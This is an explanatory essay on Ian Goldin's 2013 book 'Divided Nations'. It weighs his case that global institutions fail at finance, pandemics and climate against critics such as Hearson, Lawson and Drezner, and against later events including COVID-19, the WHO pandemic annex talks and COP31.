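# Ian Goldin's "Divided Nations": why global governance is failing and how to reform it

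## What is "Divided Nations", and what does it claim?

*Divided Nations* is a 2013 book by the economist Ian Goldin about global governance. This term covers the rules, bodies and habits of cooperation that countries use to handle shared problems without a world government. Goldin argues that the bodies governments set up in the 1940s, above all the United Nations (UN), the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank, cannot manage the dangers of a closely connected world. He illustrates this with finance, pandemics, climate change, cyber security and migration, and ends with five principles for deciding when and how countries should act together.

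Goldin has worked inside the system he criticises. According to the University of Oxford's *Professor Ian Goldin* page, he advised President Nelson Mandela while running the Development Bank of Southern Africa, moved to the World Bank in 2001 and was a vice-president there from 2003 to 2006. He then became the founding director of the Oxford Martin School, a research institute where people from different disciplines work on large global problems. Oxford University Press published the book on 14 March 2013 as the first in a series it produced with the school. In *Divided Nations*, a review for the London School of Economics (LSE), Martin Hearson (2013) found Goldin most convincing on how international bureaucracies work, but was less comfortable with the outlook that comes with such a career, in which national governments are mainly obstacles.

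### The institutions and who controls them

Nearly every country belongs to the UN, which tries to keep the peace and coordinates agencies that work on issues such as refugees and food aid. Each member has one vote in the General Assembly, but most of the assembly's resolutions aren't binding. Only the Security Council can make binding decisions on war and sanctions, and the United States, China, Russia, France and Britain can each veto them.

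The IMF and the World Bank are called the Bretton Woods institutions after the place where governments planned them in 1944. The IMF looks after international monetary stability and lends to countries that cannot pay their foreign bills. The World Bank finances development in poorer countries. According to the IMF, all its powers formally rest with a board of governors. Each of the 191 members has one governor, usually a finance minister or central bank chief, but votes roughly follow economic size. GlobalCapital's *IMF must rebalance vote shares to avoid division* puts the American share at 16.5%. Some major decisions need 85% of the votes, so the United States, the only member with more than 15%, can block them. It also held 16.05% of the votes in the World Bank's main lending arm in April 2026, according to the World Bank's *United States* page.

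The World Trade Organization (WTO) is where governments negotiate trade rules and bring complaints against each other. Its members decide by consensus, so in practice almost any of them can delay decisions. The World Health Organization (WHO) tracks outbreaks, issues guidance and coordinates the response. An assembly of its member states sets its policy and budget, and the WHO cannot enter a country with an epidemic without the government's consent.

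The G7 and G20 are informal groups with no founding treaty or permanent staff. The G7 consists of the United States, Japan, Germany, France, Britain, Italy and Canada. When Goldin wrote, Russia still belonged and the group was called the G8. The G20 adds large emerging economies such as China, India and Brazil. Leaders agree on statements, but each government decides whether to carry them out. In *Do We Need New Global Institutions?* (The Globalist, 2013), an excerpt adapted from the book, Goldin calls the G7's membership out of date. He considers the G20 more legitimate, but thinks it lacks the authority and capacity to do what people expect of it.

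### Public goods and the temptation to let others pay

According to Goldin, these bodies should supply global public goods, which benefit all countries whether or not they helped to pay for them. A stable climate is the usual example. Such goods run into a collective action problem, in which all would gain from cooperating but each has a reason to leave the cost to others.

Ten households share a private road. Every £30 that one household spends on repairs is worth £10 to each of the ten. If they all spend £30, each gets £100 worth of better road. But a household deciding alone gets back only £10 of its own £30, whatever the neighbours do, so each household keeps its money and the road isn't repaired.

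Countries can also promise to pay and then not do it. The review essay *Western Pessimism, Asian Optimism* (2014), which treats public goods as the core of Goldin's analysis, gives two examples of such free-riding: governments that fail to curb their emissions and governments that fail to pay their dues for action already agreed. Goldin used the older example of the Aral Sea when he launched the book at the LSE, according to David Wood's notes on the lecture, *The burning need for better supra-national governance* (dw2, 2013). Several countries drew water from the sea, each doing what was right for itself, and it dried up.

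### The argument

Goldin begins with hyper-connectivity, his word for the dense, fast links of travel, trade, finance and data that now join countries. A local problem can spread worldwide along these links before governments have met to discuss it. In *Cascading risk*, an article about the book, Goldin (2013) gives the example of the 2009 swine flu, which had documented infections in 74 countries less than three months after the first case in Mexico. The same links create systemic risk, the risk that a whole system breaks down rather than just one part of it, as the financial system nearly did in 2008.

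Hearson doubts that these problems are very new. The influenza of 1918 may have killed 50 million people without airliners to spread it, financial crises struck in the 1930s and the 1970s, and governments had already faced a threat to the atmosphere when they banned the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. He is right about the history, but Goldin needs to show only that problems spread faster than governments can agree, and the swine flu dates fit that well enough. The history does more to weaken the idea that hyper-connectivity is the main cause of the failure, since governments cooperated badly long before it existed.

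Goldin also argues that global institutions have only the powers their members grant. The book says that the members "circumscribe" the institutions' power, as quoted in HuffPost UK's *Book Review*. In an interview, Pod Academy's *Divided Nations*, Goldin concedes that the institutions lack skills and money but puts more weight on the mandate and legitimacy that governments withhold. According to Wood's notes, he told the LSE audience that he had sat on two commissions on reforming the Bretton Woods institutions. He said the commissions were full of clever and well-meaning people, but no real reform followed because governments want these institutions weak. *Western Pessimism, Asian Optimism* reviews Goldin's book alongside one by the Singaporean diplomat Kishore Mahbubani, who also says the weakness is deliberate and that the United States led the Western strategy behind it.

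Powerful states then ignore the rules that do exist. Goldin often compares this with football, where a star player who gets a red card has to leave the pitch like anyone else. If the top clubs could refuse, there would soon be no game, and in global governance, he says, the big players do refuse. In his account of the euro, France and Germany were the first to break the Maastricht Treaty's limits on debt and deficits. They went unpunished, and the southern members concluded that breaking the limits was now allowed. Such behaviour continues, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes how rivalry and defection among the major powers now interact with long-standing defects in global governance.

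Goldin argues that politicians think in electoral terms, so they have little to gain from making sacrifices today to avert a disaster after they have left office. He adds that they blame international bodies for failures and take credit for successes. Hearson is uneasy with this part of the argument because he reads Goldin as treating it as a strength that some organisations can act outside the constraints of elections every four or five years. He notes that Goldin's positive example is the WTO, which campaigners have long accused of undermining democratic governments.

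Finally, economic weight has shifted, but the distribution of votes and seats in global institutions has not. Goldin puts the lag at twenty or thirty years and says the distribution of power still reflects the world of the 1960s. The G7 countries are too busy with domestic problems to lead and are unwilling to share power. The emerging powers have poverty to deal with and are not ready to take over.

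The evidence for this last step is good and has strengthened since Goldin wrote. China's share of the world economy rose from 3.6% in 2000 to 17.7% in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026). Reforms after the 2008 crisis made China the third-largest voter at the IMF and the World Bank, but it still has the widest gap of any member between its share of the economy and its share of the votes. Americans have held the World Bank presidency since the beginning. Many observers count China's frustration among the reasons it set up its own development bank, the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, where it has 26.4% of the votes.

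Attempts to close the gap have made little progress. In December 2023 the IMF's members approved a 50% rise in quotas, the sums that members commit and that largely determine their votes, but left voting shares unchanged, as Central Banking's *IMF members approve 50% increase in quotas* reported. The increase was still waiting for the US Congress in April 2026, according to Reuters' *IMF's Georgieva says finalizing quota review would ensure 'scary' lending firepower* (2026). Members have agreed to work on a new formula, and so far the IMF has published principles to guide the discussion. Progress is slow because the reform cannot pass without the vote of the United States, which could lose its veto as a result. GlobalCapital cites reports that rerunning the formula from 2010 would give China over seven percentage points more and take about 2.5 from the United States, leaving it with around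 14%, below the 15% it needs for a veto.

Former WTO head Pascal Lamy and Goldin observe that consensus came fairly easily in the 1940s because a few victorious countries held most of the power. If so, spreading votes more fairly should make institutions more acceptable but agreement harder to reach. Goldin's solution is to stop requiring everyone's agreement, and he offers five principles for doing so.

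### Why these five cases?

Goldin (2013), in *Divided nations*, does not give each danger its own chapter. The five chapters run in this order:

1. New global governance challenges
2. Reconciling global, national, and local interests
3. Rethinking reform: nations, networks, and knowledge
4. The power of one: the role of individuals
5. What can be done?

In the interview with Pod Academy, Goldin says the five dangers are examples of problems no country can settle alone, not a full list or the most important ones. He is not sure "threat" is the right word for all of them, since migration is also an opportunity.

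He does, however, separate finance and health, which already have strong global institutions, from climate, cyber security and migration, which he calls "orphans of the system". Finance has the strongest institutions, with the most money and data and with leaders who know one another, which is why their failure in 2008 worries him so much. Climate has a scientific panel that advises governments but cannot give them orders. "Orphan" is a little strong for climate, which has had a UN treaty since 1992, but Goldin finds that it lacks a body with executive power. He could name no international organisation for cyber security. Migration had one, but important countries stayed outside it, including China, which joined in 2016.

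Goldin's chosen examples cannot prove that global governance in general is failing, and he also gives examples of it working, such as air traffic control and the post. The Universal Postal Union dates from 1874, seventy years before the institutions he calls outdated, so their age cannot be the problem. According to Wood's notes, Goldin says air traffic control works because no one has a different interest. This explanation is more useful than blaming "yesterday's structures" because it separates problems where countries only need to coordinate from those where they want different things.

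Goldin told Pod Academy that the book's purpose is to raise questions and suggest possible answers, and that it would be presumptuous to claim to have all the answers. Publishers Weekly's unkind review, *Divided Nations* (2013), found nothing truly controversial in the book. That seems wrong, because Goldin writes in *Cascading risk* that coordination on global problems invariably means giving up some national sovereignty, which many voters and governments oppose.

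### Effective for whom?

Political scientists have a different complaint. In his review of the book, also titled *Divided Nations*, Fred Lawson grants that the world's problems are severe and that Goldin makes a compelling case that the world has become connected faster than its institutions have adapted. But he asks for whom governance is supposed to be effective. States found it in their interest to ignore the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gas emissions, and the intellectual property provisions in the Doha Round of trade talks, and nothing stopped them. In that sense, Lawson writes, global governance is working very effectively. He argues that people who call it a failure include the common good in the definition without saying so, and so play down the hard realities of political life.

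Goldin can answer without appealing to the common good. The ten households on the private road all follow their own interests, yet each ends up £70 worse off than it could have been, so the arrangement fails by their own measure. He makes a similar point about Scottish fishermen, who may find nothing left to catch, however careful they have been, because everyone else has been fishing too. He told Pod Academy that wanting to bring power home is understandable, but that the most important decisions will still be made in Brussels, Washington or Beijing, and a country that stays away from them ends up with less control over its future. In a passage quoted by HuffPost UK, he therefore asks readers to imagine that sovereignty "is not just about preventing but also about enabling". A government that accepts a limit on its catch, for example, gives up some freedom but still has fish to catch.

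This works as long as every household wants the road mended. But a household that owns a garage and makes its living repairing broken axles is better off with the potholes, and no talk of enabling will change its mind. Reviewing *Divided Nations* for *Times Higher Education*, Dries Lesage (2013) thinks that climate change is full of such cases. Lesage asks who will stop the fossil fuel boom in the United States, and why developing countries should slow their growth when the old industrial countries did most of the damage.

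*Western Pessimism, Asian Optimism* reports that Goldin counters this with the economist Nicholas Stern's estimate that the benefits of acting on climate change would be ten times the costs. With a surplus that large, the winners could compensate the garage owner and still come out far ahead. HuffPost UK's reviewer, whose article promotes a campaign for such package deals, wants negotiations built around this idea, for example by using a tax on currency trading to compensate the countries that lose most from cutting emissions. But somebody has to agree to pay, which is another collective action problem. Lesage found these fights over power and money "not entirely absent" from the book, and wished Goldin had written more about them.

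## Do finance and pandemics show that global institutions are failing?

Finance and health are the fairest tests of Goldin's argument, because he grants that both already have strong global institutions. His account of finance is older than the book. *Global Governance and Systemic Risk in the 21st Century* (Goldin and Vogel, 2010) blamed the 2008 crisis on the way banks had become linked, and on regulators who watched the banks but not the links between them.

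### How links spread and amplify losses

Suppose ten banks can each absorb a loss of 2 and agree to share any loss equally. If one bank loses 10, it would fail on its own, but under the agreement each bank loses only 1 and all ten survive. If it loses 30 instead, each bank loses 3, which is more than it can absorb, and all ten fail. Without the agreement, only that one bank would have failed.

The ten cushions add up to 20, so sharing protects everybody from any loss up to 20 but ruins them all if the loss is larger. A long run of absorbed losses therefore gives little indication of whether the next one will be absorbed. Goldin and Vogel cite research with the same pattern, in which more connections lower the risk to each member of a network but make a breakdown of the whole network more severe.

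Sharing losses also helps only if the banks lose money at different times. If all ten have bought the same bad mortgages and each loses 3, sharing the losses still leaves each bank 3 down. Goldin and Vogel call this similarity homogeneity, and think that competition for the same high returns pushed banks into it. In real networks, most banks also have few links and a handful have a great many. A random failure will therefore probably hit one with few links and do little harm, while the failure of a highly connected bank affects nearly all the others.

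They also point to a fashion in management. Firms had learned to treat idle inventory as waste, and bankers came to see idle capital the same way. If the ten banks feel so safe that each cuts its capital cushion from 2 to 1, a loss of just over 10 is enough to bankrupt them all.

### What went wrong in 2008

The financial network grew quickly in the decade before the crisis. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as a loan or a share price. The total outstanding in derivatives traded outside exchanges rose from about $100 trillion at the turn of the century to $600 trillion in 2007, ten times the world's annual output. This total overstates the money at risk because many contracts cancel each other out, though only as long as everybody pays. As evidence of sameness, Goldin and Vogel cite Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England, who found correlations as high as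 0.9 between 2004 and 2007, where 1 would mean moving in lockstep. The figure is weaker evidence than it looks because they don't say what he was comparing.

The international rules for banks did not account for all this. Under Basel II, standards that central bankers and supervisors had negotiated in Basel, Switzerland, regulators checked whether each bank held enough capital for its own risks, and they let large banks measure those risks with their own models. Nobody had to work out what would happen if all the banks got into trouble together. Banks could also shed risk on paper by buying credit default swaps, a kind of insurance against a borrower's default, and the sellers could pass the risk on again, in some cases hundreds of times.

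When Americans with poor credit began to default on their mortgages, no bank knew which of the others would end up with the losses. Banks hoarded cash and sold assets for less than they were worth. The IMF had not foreseen the crisis, and in *Risk and Complexity*, Goldin and Kutarna (2017) quote its April 2007 judgment that the trouble in subprime mortgages was "not likely to pose a serious systemic risk". They also show that the three largest American banks, which were hubs of the financial system, raised their market share from 10% to 40% between 1990 and 2008, and that their executives knew no government would dare to let them fail.

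Goldin draws his gloomiest conclusion from the failure of oversight in finance, the best-equipped field. He and Vogel argue that if the institutions overseeing finance couldn't see a systemic risk building up, those responsible for pandemics or the internet, which understand their fields much less well, will probably do worse.

This doesn't quite follow, because an institution's success depends on its opponents as well as its equipment, and finance has unusually rich opponents of regulation. Goldin and Vogel themselves report that large international banks captured their regulators and shaped Basel II to suit their interests. No industry of that size profits from influenza. A stronger global authority would not obviously have helped either, since economists, regulators and the IMF all believed that markets had become safer, and an authority that shared this belief would have made the same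 mistake in more countries.

Goldin and Vogel concede that fairer votes, though overdue, would not have helped anyone predict the crisis or respond to it better. This is in tension with the book's complaints about outdated voting shares. If they are right, giving China its proper weight at the IMF would make the institution fairer and more widely accepted, but the ability to spot systemic risk would have to come from somewhere else.

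### Did the system work after all?

The American political scientist Daniel Drezner starts his account roughly where theirs ends. In *The System Worked*, Drezner (2014) judges global economic governance by three tests: how the world economy fared (outcomes), whether institutions adopted useful policies (outputs), and whether they adapted to the shift in economic power (processes). He thinks it passed all three, though not brilliantly, and calls its performance "good enough".

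His comparison for outcomes is the Great Depression, the last financial crisis on a similar scale. The first blow was heavier in 2008. After a year, industrial output had fallen further than in the year after the 1929 crash, and trade had fallen more than twice as far. Then the paths parted:

| Four years after the start | From 1929 | From 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| World industrial output | About two-thirds of its starting level | 10% above it |
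| World trade | 25% below | More than 5% above |

On policy, Drezner points out that governments mostly kept their markets open. The WTO estimated in 2013 that all the protectionist measures G20 countries had taken since the crisis had cut trade by 0.2%. Central banks lowered interest rates together and opened swap lines, which let one central bank exchange its currency for another's. A Brazilian bank with dollar debts could then borrow dollars at home when nobody abroad would lend. The IMF arranged more than $140 billion in loans for seventeen countries in ten months, and the G20 agreed to triple the IMF's resources to $750 billion.

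The processes are the weakest of the three. The G20 replaced the G8 as the main forum for economic questions, and the committee that sets the Basel rules grew from 13 members to 27 by admitting large emerging economies. But Drezner also counted on a reform of IMF votes that the US Congress had not yet approved, and Congress has not yet approved the later round of quota increases either.

Drezner admits that it is hard to know whether the institutions caused the recovery or governments would have done the same without them. His best evidence that they mattered is Germany, whose finance minister mocked the "crass Keynesianism" of other countries' spending plans in December 2008. Under pressure from economists and its G20 partners, Germany then enacted the third-largest stimulus in the world. Doing better than in the 1930s is also a low standard. From 2008 to 2012 the rich economies grew by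 only 0.5% a year on average, against 5.2% elsewhere. Drezner blames national and European policy for that. His explanation is persuasive for the euro, but it is also convenient for his thesis because it spares the global institutions from blame.

The same global institutions were bad at seeing the financial crisis start but good at containing it, and most of the disagreement about their performance disappears once prevention and containment are judged separately. Drezner concedes that Basel II failed to prevent banking crises and arguably made them worse. Goldin and Vogel concede that the emergency measures would probably bring about a recovery.

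Goldin and Drezner do disagree about reform, and Drezner's case is stronger. Goldin and Vogel wrote in January 2010 that the banking lobby had ruled out any fundamental change. That November the G20 approved Basel III. Drezner says the Basel Committee kept it largely intact despite fierce resistance from the industry. It tripled the core capital that banks must hold and included the first rules meant to keep them working when whole markets seize up. In the example of the ten banks, tripling each bank's cushion from 2 to 6 would let them survive the loss of 30 that ruined them before, though a loss of 61 would still make them all fail together.

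It is less clear that the new cushions are in the right place. The IMF still judged the risks to be elevated in its *Global Financial Stability Report* of October 2025, citing high asset prices, strain in government bond markets and the growing role of lenders that are not banks, such as investment funds. Banks are exposed to these lenders, but the Basel rules apply only to banks. Goldin's warning that finance will move faster than its regulators has therefore held up better than his prediction that they would do nothing.

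Drezner uses the swap lines to show that the existing system works, but they also support Goldin's case for small, flexible groups. A few central banks arranged them among themselves, without waiting for the IMF's whole membership to agree.

### Airports, swine flu and the WHO

Goldin and Kutarna warned in 2017 that a pandemic in a major financial centre was at least as likely to cause the next financial crisis as a repeat of 2008. This was close to what happened in March 2020, when COVID-19 set off panic selling even of US government bonds and the Federal Reserve had to expand its swap lines again.

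Goldin argues that diseases spread through hubs, just as financial losses do. He told Pod Academy that Oxford researchers had mapped how a pandemic starting anywhere could get round the world in 48 hours. He said the spread of swine flu from Mexico matched airline traffic exactly, with big airports such as Heathrow acting as "super spreaders". He compared these airports to Lehman Brothers, the investment bank whose collapse in September 2008 turned existing financial trouble into a panic.

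The comparison is only partly right, because Heathrow spreads infections when it is working normally, while Lehman's losses spread because it collapsed. Larger buffers would not prevent infections from spreading this way. Containing an outbreak requires detecting it early and then stopping or screening passengers. But a government that reports a new disease can expect other countries to cut off its flights and trade, so it has a reason to keep quiet, even though every country would be safer if all of them reported immediately.

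Goldin's figures for swine flu need a correction. In a July 2013 article for an LSE blog, he says that by June 2009 there had been more than 25,000 documented cases and at least 15,000 confirmed deaths. That would mean a death rate of 60%, which contradicts his next remark, that the world was lucky. In early June 2009 the WHO had counted about 140 deaths. Its count of confirmed deaths passed 15,000 early in 2010, so he probably combined a later death total with an early case count. His other figure, an American estimate of up to 300,000 deaths worldwide, is much more plausible because laboratories confirm only a fraction of influenza deaths. The error doesn't affect his point about how fast the virus spread, which is based on the number of countries it reached.

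Goldin's view of the WHO is surprisingly favorable. According to Hearson, he writes that it and the international health system have been "remarkably successful in the prevention of pandemics". He sees the WHO as an example of a transgovernmental network, in which officials and experts from several countries settle technical matters directly with one another. But the system did not prevent swine flu, which the WHO declared a pandemic, and by Goldin's own account the world escaped more serious harm because the virus was mild.

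Hearson makes the same objection with a better example. In 2007 Indonesia had more deaths from bird flu than any other country. It was sending virus samples abroad and wanted guaranteed access to any vaccine made from them. Talks at the WHO reached a stalemate, and Indonesia stopped sending samples. Officials and experts could not settle this among themselves, because vaccine would be scarce in a pandemic and each government would want its own people to come first. Hearson expected the response to the next pandemic to be split between rich and poor countries, as usual.

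Goldin also suggests that the WHO's greatest success may be the eradication of smallpox in the 1970s, long before hyper-connectivity. This is evidence that an institution from the 1940s can do great things in a divided world, but it is less evidence of how quickly it can act. Health workers had a good smallpox vaccine and years to use it, and they have neither when a new respiratory virus emerges.

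### COVID-19

The first reports of an unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan reached the WHO on 31 December 2019. The virus spread to every inhabited continent within two months, which was much slower than 48 hours but faster than most governments responded.

The WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020. Its member states later asked for an official review, and the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response concluded in 2021 that the declaration could have come at least a week earlier. The panel was equally critical of governments, many of which spent February waiting to see what would happen. It wanted the WHO to be able to publish information about outbreaks without a government's approval and to send investigators at short notice. The WHO lacked those powers because its members had never granted them, which is Goldin's criticism of global institutions in general.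 His praise for the WHO's record has held up much less well, since the WHO estimates that the pandemic had led to nearly 15 million deaths by the end of 2021.

Vaccines went much as Hearson had expected. Scientists shared the genetic sequence of the virus in January 2020, and companies had working vaccines within a year. COVAX, the international scheme for distributing them fairly, aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but delivered fewer than half. Rich countries had bought up much of the early supply, and India, where COVAX's main supplier was based, held back exports while its own people were dying. Hearson also thought national capacity would decide how well countries coped, but he was only partly right, since the United States had as much capacity as any country and lost more than a million people.

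In their 2010 paper, Goldin and Vogel warned against trimming reserves too far and mentioned hospitals that had cut their stocks of oxygen as an example. Hospitals in Delhi ran out of oxygen in the spring of 2021, although demand on that scale would have emptied most stockpiles.

### The agreement and its missing annex

On 20 May 2025, the WHO's member governments responded by adopting a Pandemic Agreement, which the WHO describes as the first of its kind and legally binding. But they postponed the hardest part, an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing. According to the WHO's summary of the plan (2026), countries would quickly share dangerous pathogens and their genetic data, and would get rapid and fair access to the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments.

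This dispute repeats Indonesia's 2007 quarrel on a larger scale. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that Indonesia, speaking for a group of countries from several regions, told the November round that no country wants its response to the next pandemic to depend on charity. The African countries insist that sharing pathogens and sharing benefits must carry equal weight. They have proposed that countries or regions keep control of the samples and data, and that a manufacturer sign a contract with the WHO before it can use them.

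One argument against such a bargain is that companies may get hold of the genetic sequence anyway. Pakistan replied that finding a sequence somewhere is not the same as having lawful and traceable access to it, and that countries will share faster when they can see what they get in return. The reply is sensible, but the possibility that companies will get the sequence anyway is also why poorer countries want a contract in advance. A country with a new virus has something to bargain with for only a few days. Once the sequence is online, the country has to rely on goodwill, and COVAX showed the limits of that.

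The agreement cannot take effect without the annex. After the September talks, Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reported for the advocacy group Third World Network that delegates still had no consensus even on what counts as a pathogen with pandemic potential. The ninth round ended on 13 November 2026 without a deal. Its Brazilian co-chair spoke of considerable progress on access and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026), and the negotiators plan further rounds in January, February and March. They hope to finish in time for the World Health Assembly in May 2027, two years after the agreement. Goldin would call this slow, and it is, but the delay comes from a conflict over who gets scarce medicine, which a more modern institution would also face.

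The WHO lost its largest funder when the United States left in January 2026. Lin (2026), writing for the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, puts the organisation's budget for 2026 and 2027 at $4.2 billion, down from a planned $5.3 billion, and says that 2,371 of its 9,401 staff left in about half a year. The Star's *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* (2026) reports that China now pays the largest membership dues but gave little beyond that in 2025. China has promised $500 million over five years, but according to Lin there was still no record of payment 17 months later.

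The United States also opposed a non-binding UN declaration on pandemics. Governments had planned to approve it by consensus in September, but objections from the United States and a few other countries forced a vote. It passed by 153 to 3 on 12 October 2026, with only Argentina and Israel joining the United States against it (allAfrica, 2026). So most countries are willing to continue without the United States. But if they finish the annex, it will not bind the United States, where Pfizer and Moderna have their headquarters.

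## What reforms does Goldin propose, and would they work?

Goldin doesn't expect nearly 200 governments to agree on anything as contentious as the pandemic annex. He told Pod Academy that the idea was "a total fantasy", and that politicians use the failure of global talks as an excuse to do nothing. He wants a few important countries to act first and the others to join later. With Ngaire Woods, the dean of Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, he devised five principles for deciding which problems need global action and which countries should take part.

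### The five principles

Under subsidiarity, governments handle a problem at the lowest level able to solve it. Goldin writes in The Globalist that they have to act together when failing to act in time would have "dramatic and irreversible consequences". National governments, neighbouring countries, companies or charities can deal with most problems, which don't meet that test. Climate change meets it because carbon dioxide warms the whole planet wherever it comes from, and much of it stays in the air for centuries. Even then, countries need to agree only on national targets, and each can decide whether to meet its target with a carbon tax, nuclear power or better insulation.

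Selective inclusion means limiting talks to the countries able to solve a problem and those most affected by it. For climate change, Goldin wants the talks to include the twenty countries that produce over 80% of emissions and badly affected ones such as Bangladesh. (He told Pod Academy that the twenty produce 95%, which is too high.) The victims have to be there because the polluters would otherwise "just agree among themselves to cause more of a problem".

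Goldin then applies variable geometry, in which different countries take part in different issues and at different stages. Each stage should involve the minimum number of countries it needs, since he writes that eight leaders can settle something over lunch in a way that 192 cannot. Climate talks would therefore split in two, with one group of countries discussing how to cut emissions and another how to cope with the damage.

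Goldin's test of legitimacy comes from the red card in football. Rules are legitimate if a government still accepts them as a whole when one goes against it. Canada did not do so in 2011. It had promised under the Kyoto Protocol to cut its emissions, but they had risen, and it announced that it would leave the treaty rather than buy credits to cover the gap. Hearson thinks this principle is really about an institution's perceived authority, and he has a point. A weak government may obey an unfair rule because it fears the consequences, and Goldin's test would count that rule as legitimate.

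The last principle is enforceability, meaning that governments can be made to keep their promises. Since no single power can force them, Goldin relies on governments reviewing one another and on journalists and campaigners exposing the ones that fall short. The Paris Agreement of 2015 works in much the same way. Governments report their progress and experts review the reports, but nobody penalises a country for missing its target.

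Since January 2026, the European Union (EU) has charged importers for the emissions from making steel, cement and a few other goods, minus any carbon price already paid abroad. This gives exporting countries a reason to put their own price on carbon and keep the money. But many of them regard the charge as protectionism, and they complained about it again at the November 2026 climate talks, according to *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026). The charge is easier to enforce than a promise but less legitimate in Goldin's sense. He wants both enforceability and legitimacy, and doesn't say which matters more when they conflict.

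### Should Tuvalu have a say on emissions?

Goldin writes that Tuvalu, a Pacific country of about 10,000 people on low-lying atolls, does not need to be represented in talks on how to cut emissions. He says the same of the rest of the Alliance of Small Island States, the group in which such countries negotiate. He argues that they should join when the talks turn to irreversible damage. In his July 2013 article, he takes the same position on the Maldives.

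There is a case for leaving Tuvalu out of the talks on emissions, since it has almost no emissions to cut and an extra country with a veto makes agreement harder. But Goldin's own reason for including victims applies most strongly to those talks, because the large emitters would decide there how much damage to cause, before Tuvalu joined the talks on damage.

The 2009 climate summit in Copenhagen helps to test the idea. The United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa worked out the core of a deal among themselves. Several countries, including Tuvalu, objected, and the conference merely "took note" of the result. Most countries later signed up anyway, so a small group did get something started, but the way it did so caused lasting resentment.

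Nearly every country took part in the talks in Paris six years later. The large emitters had settled on limiting warming to 2°C, while the island states wanted 1.5°C. The foreign minister of the Marshall Islands formed a coalition of rich and poor countries that came to include the EU and the United States. In the final agreement, governments promised to keep warming well below 2°C and to try for 1.5°C. They also asked the UN's climate science panel to study the lower figure. In 2018 the panel reported that meeting it would require net zero carbon dioxide emissions by around 2050, and many governments and companies then adopted that date as their target. Small islands had changed the discussion of how far emissions should fall, from which Goldin would have excluded them.

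The Paris Agreement also supports some of Goldin's other ideas. He had suggested that the EU and China could agree on something without waiting for the United States. Instead, the United States and China announced targets together in November 2014, which made it easier for others to follow. The agreement applied subsidiarity by letting each government choose its own target, which persuaded nearly every country to join but left enforcement weak. The United States has left the agreement twice, most recently in January 2026, and faced no penalty either time.

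### Would a smaller group have saved the Antalya talks?

The UN climate talks in Antalya, Turkey, ended on 22 November 2026 without an overall agreement. Winters and Bittle (2026), in *How COP31 became climate diplomacy’s ‘darkest moment’*, report that nobody had expected a breakthrough, but delegates had hoped to keep up the momentum on clean energy. The draft "Antalya pact" had no clear references to curbing fossil fuels or increasing climate finance, the money that helps poorer countries cut emissions and adapt. According to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026), the EU, Britain and several vulnerable countries rejected it in the final hours. Goodfellow (2026), in *The COP We Need #6*, names the Marshall Islands, Vanuatu, Belize and Panama among them. The draft reaffirmed the 1.5°C goal but also acknowledged that temperatures are expected to pass 1.5°C in the coming years (Das, 2026, *COP31 ends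 with no major deal*). Island states got the goal adopted in Paris, but they have not secured the emissions cuts that would have met it.

Chatterjee and Kung, who write for the advocacy group Third World Network and rely partly on unnamed sources, blame the EU. They say it threatened to walk out unless the text mentioned a transition away from fossil fuels, and claimed that 130 countries supported it. The African and Arab groups opposed this, as did some of the island states and the Like-minded Developing Countries, whose members include China, India and Saudi Arabia. Goldin told Pod Academy that a "representative sample" of the victims would be enough, but here there were victims on both sides, so the choice of sample could have determined the outcome.

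A meeting of the twenty largest emitters would have had the same argument, because the EU, China, India and Saudi Arabia would all have been there. The G20 is a similar group, whose members produce about four-fifths of the world's emissions. In July 2023 its energy ministers failed to agree on phasing down fossil fuels, but that December almost 200 governments meeting in Dubai agreed on "transitioning away" from them. The wording was vague and isn't binding, but the larger meeting got further. Poorer countries and islands can put pressure on large emitters in a full conference that they can't apply from outside a smaller one.

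Voting is another way to end a deadlock. Goodfellow (2026) reports in *The COP we need* that Tuvalu wanted the conference to examine voting options, while an old proposal by Papua New Guinea and Mexico remained on hold. That proposal would allow a three-quarters majority to decide as a last resort. It would not have helped the EU in Antalya, where the EU needed nearly 150 countries and claimed the support of only 130. A large emitter could also still leave after losing a vote.

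Goldin's advice to start without everyone worked better. In Antalya, about 80 countries signed up to a target of getting 35% of the energy consumers use from electricity by 2035. Outside the negotiations, a coalition of countries is still drawing up national plans to move away from fossil fuels, even though Colombia, one of its founders, withdrew, as PBS News' *Coalition to move away from fossil fuels presses ahead without Colombia* (2026) reports. The Fossil Fuel Treaty Initiative's *COP31*, a campaign page, lists Tuvalu and Ireland as co-chairs of the next conference on this transition, in July 2027. Tuvalu will therefore help lead the kind of talks Goldin thought it could miss. But Colombia exports a great deal of coal, while Tuvalu and Ireland have very little fossil fuel production to give up, and a coalition of willing countries can grow for years without reaching the ones whose emissions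 matter most.

### Networks, citizens and the need for governments

Goldin also hopes that people will cooperate across borders without waiting for a summit. He favours transgovernmental networks like the one he sees in the WHO, and thinks governments can learn from companies. He told Pod Academy that a global corporation gets common results across many time zones and legal systems, and that governments are about fifty years behind "if they're lucky".

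Goldin thinks ordinary citizens can do a lot as well. His example is the campaign against two American bills on online piracy, which he says mobilised over 16 million people online and stopped the legislation. But he also asks whether a mass online protest is a legitimate alternative to a vote in Congress, and mentions that the Iranian police used Facebook to identify and round up people. It is also easier to stop a bill than to get 20 governments to pass one.

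For these reasons Goldin still wants governments to make the rules. A network can recommend a standard and a boycott can embarrass a company, but only governments can punish those who refuse to comply. Goldin concludes, in a passage HuffPost UK quotes, that some problems need "the hard power of legislation".

Goldin had a chance to try out a mixed coalition as vice-chair of the Oxford Martin Commission for Future Generations, which Pascal Lamy chaired. In October 2013 the commission proposed a C20-C30-C40 coalition of the G20 countries, 30 companies and 40 cities. The Oxford Martin School said the members would set measurable targets for things like efficient buildings and vehicles. In July 2014 the school brought together climate envoys, officials and business leaders, hoping to build momentum for the Paris climate talks, according to its *Leaders on climate action meet to discuss proposed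 new coalition* (2014).

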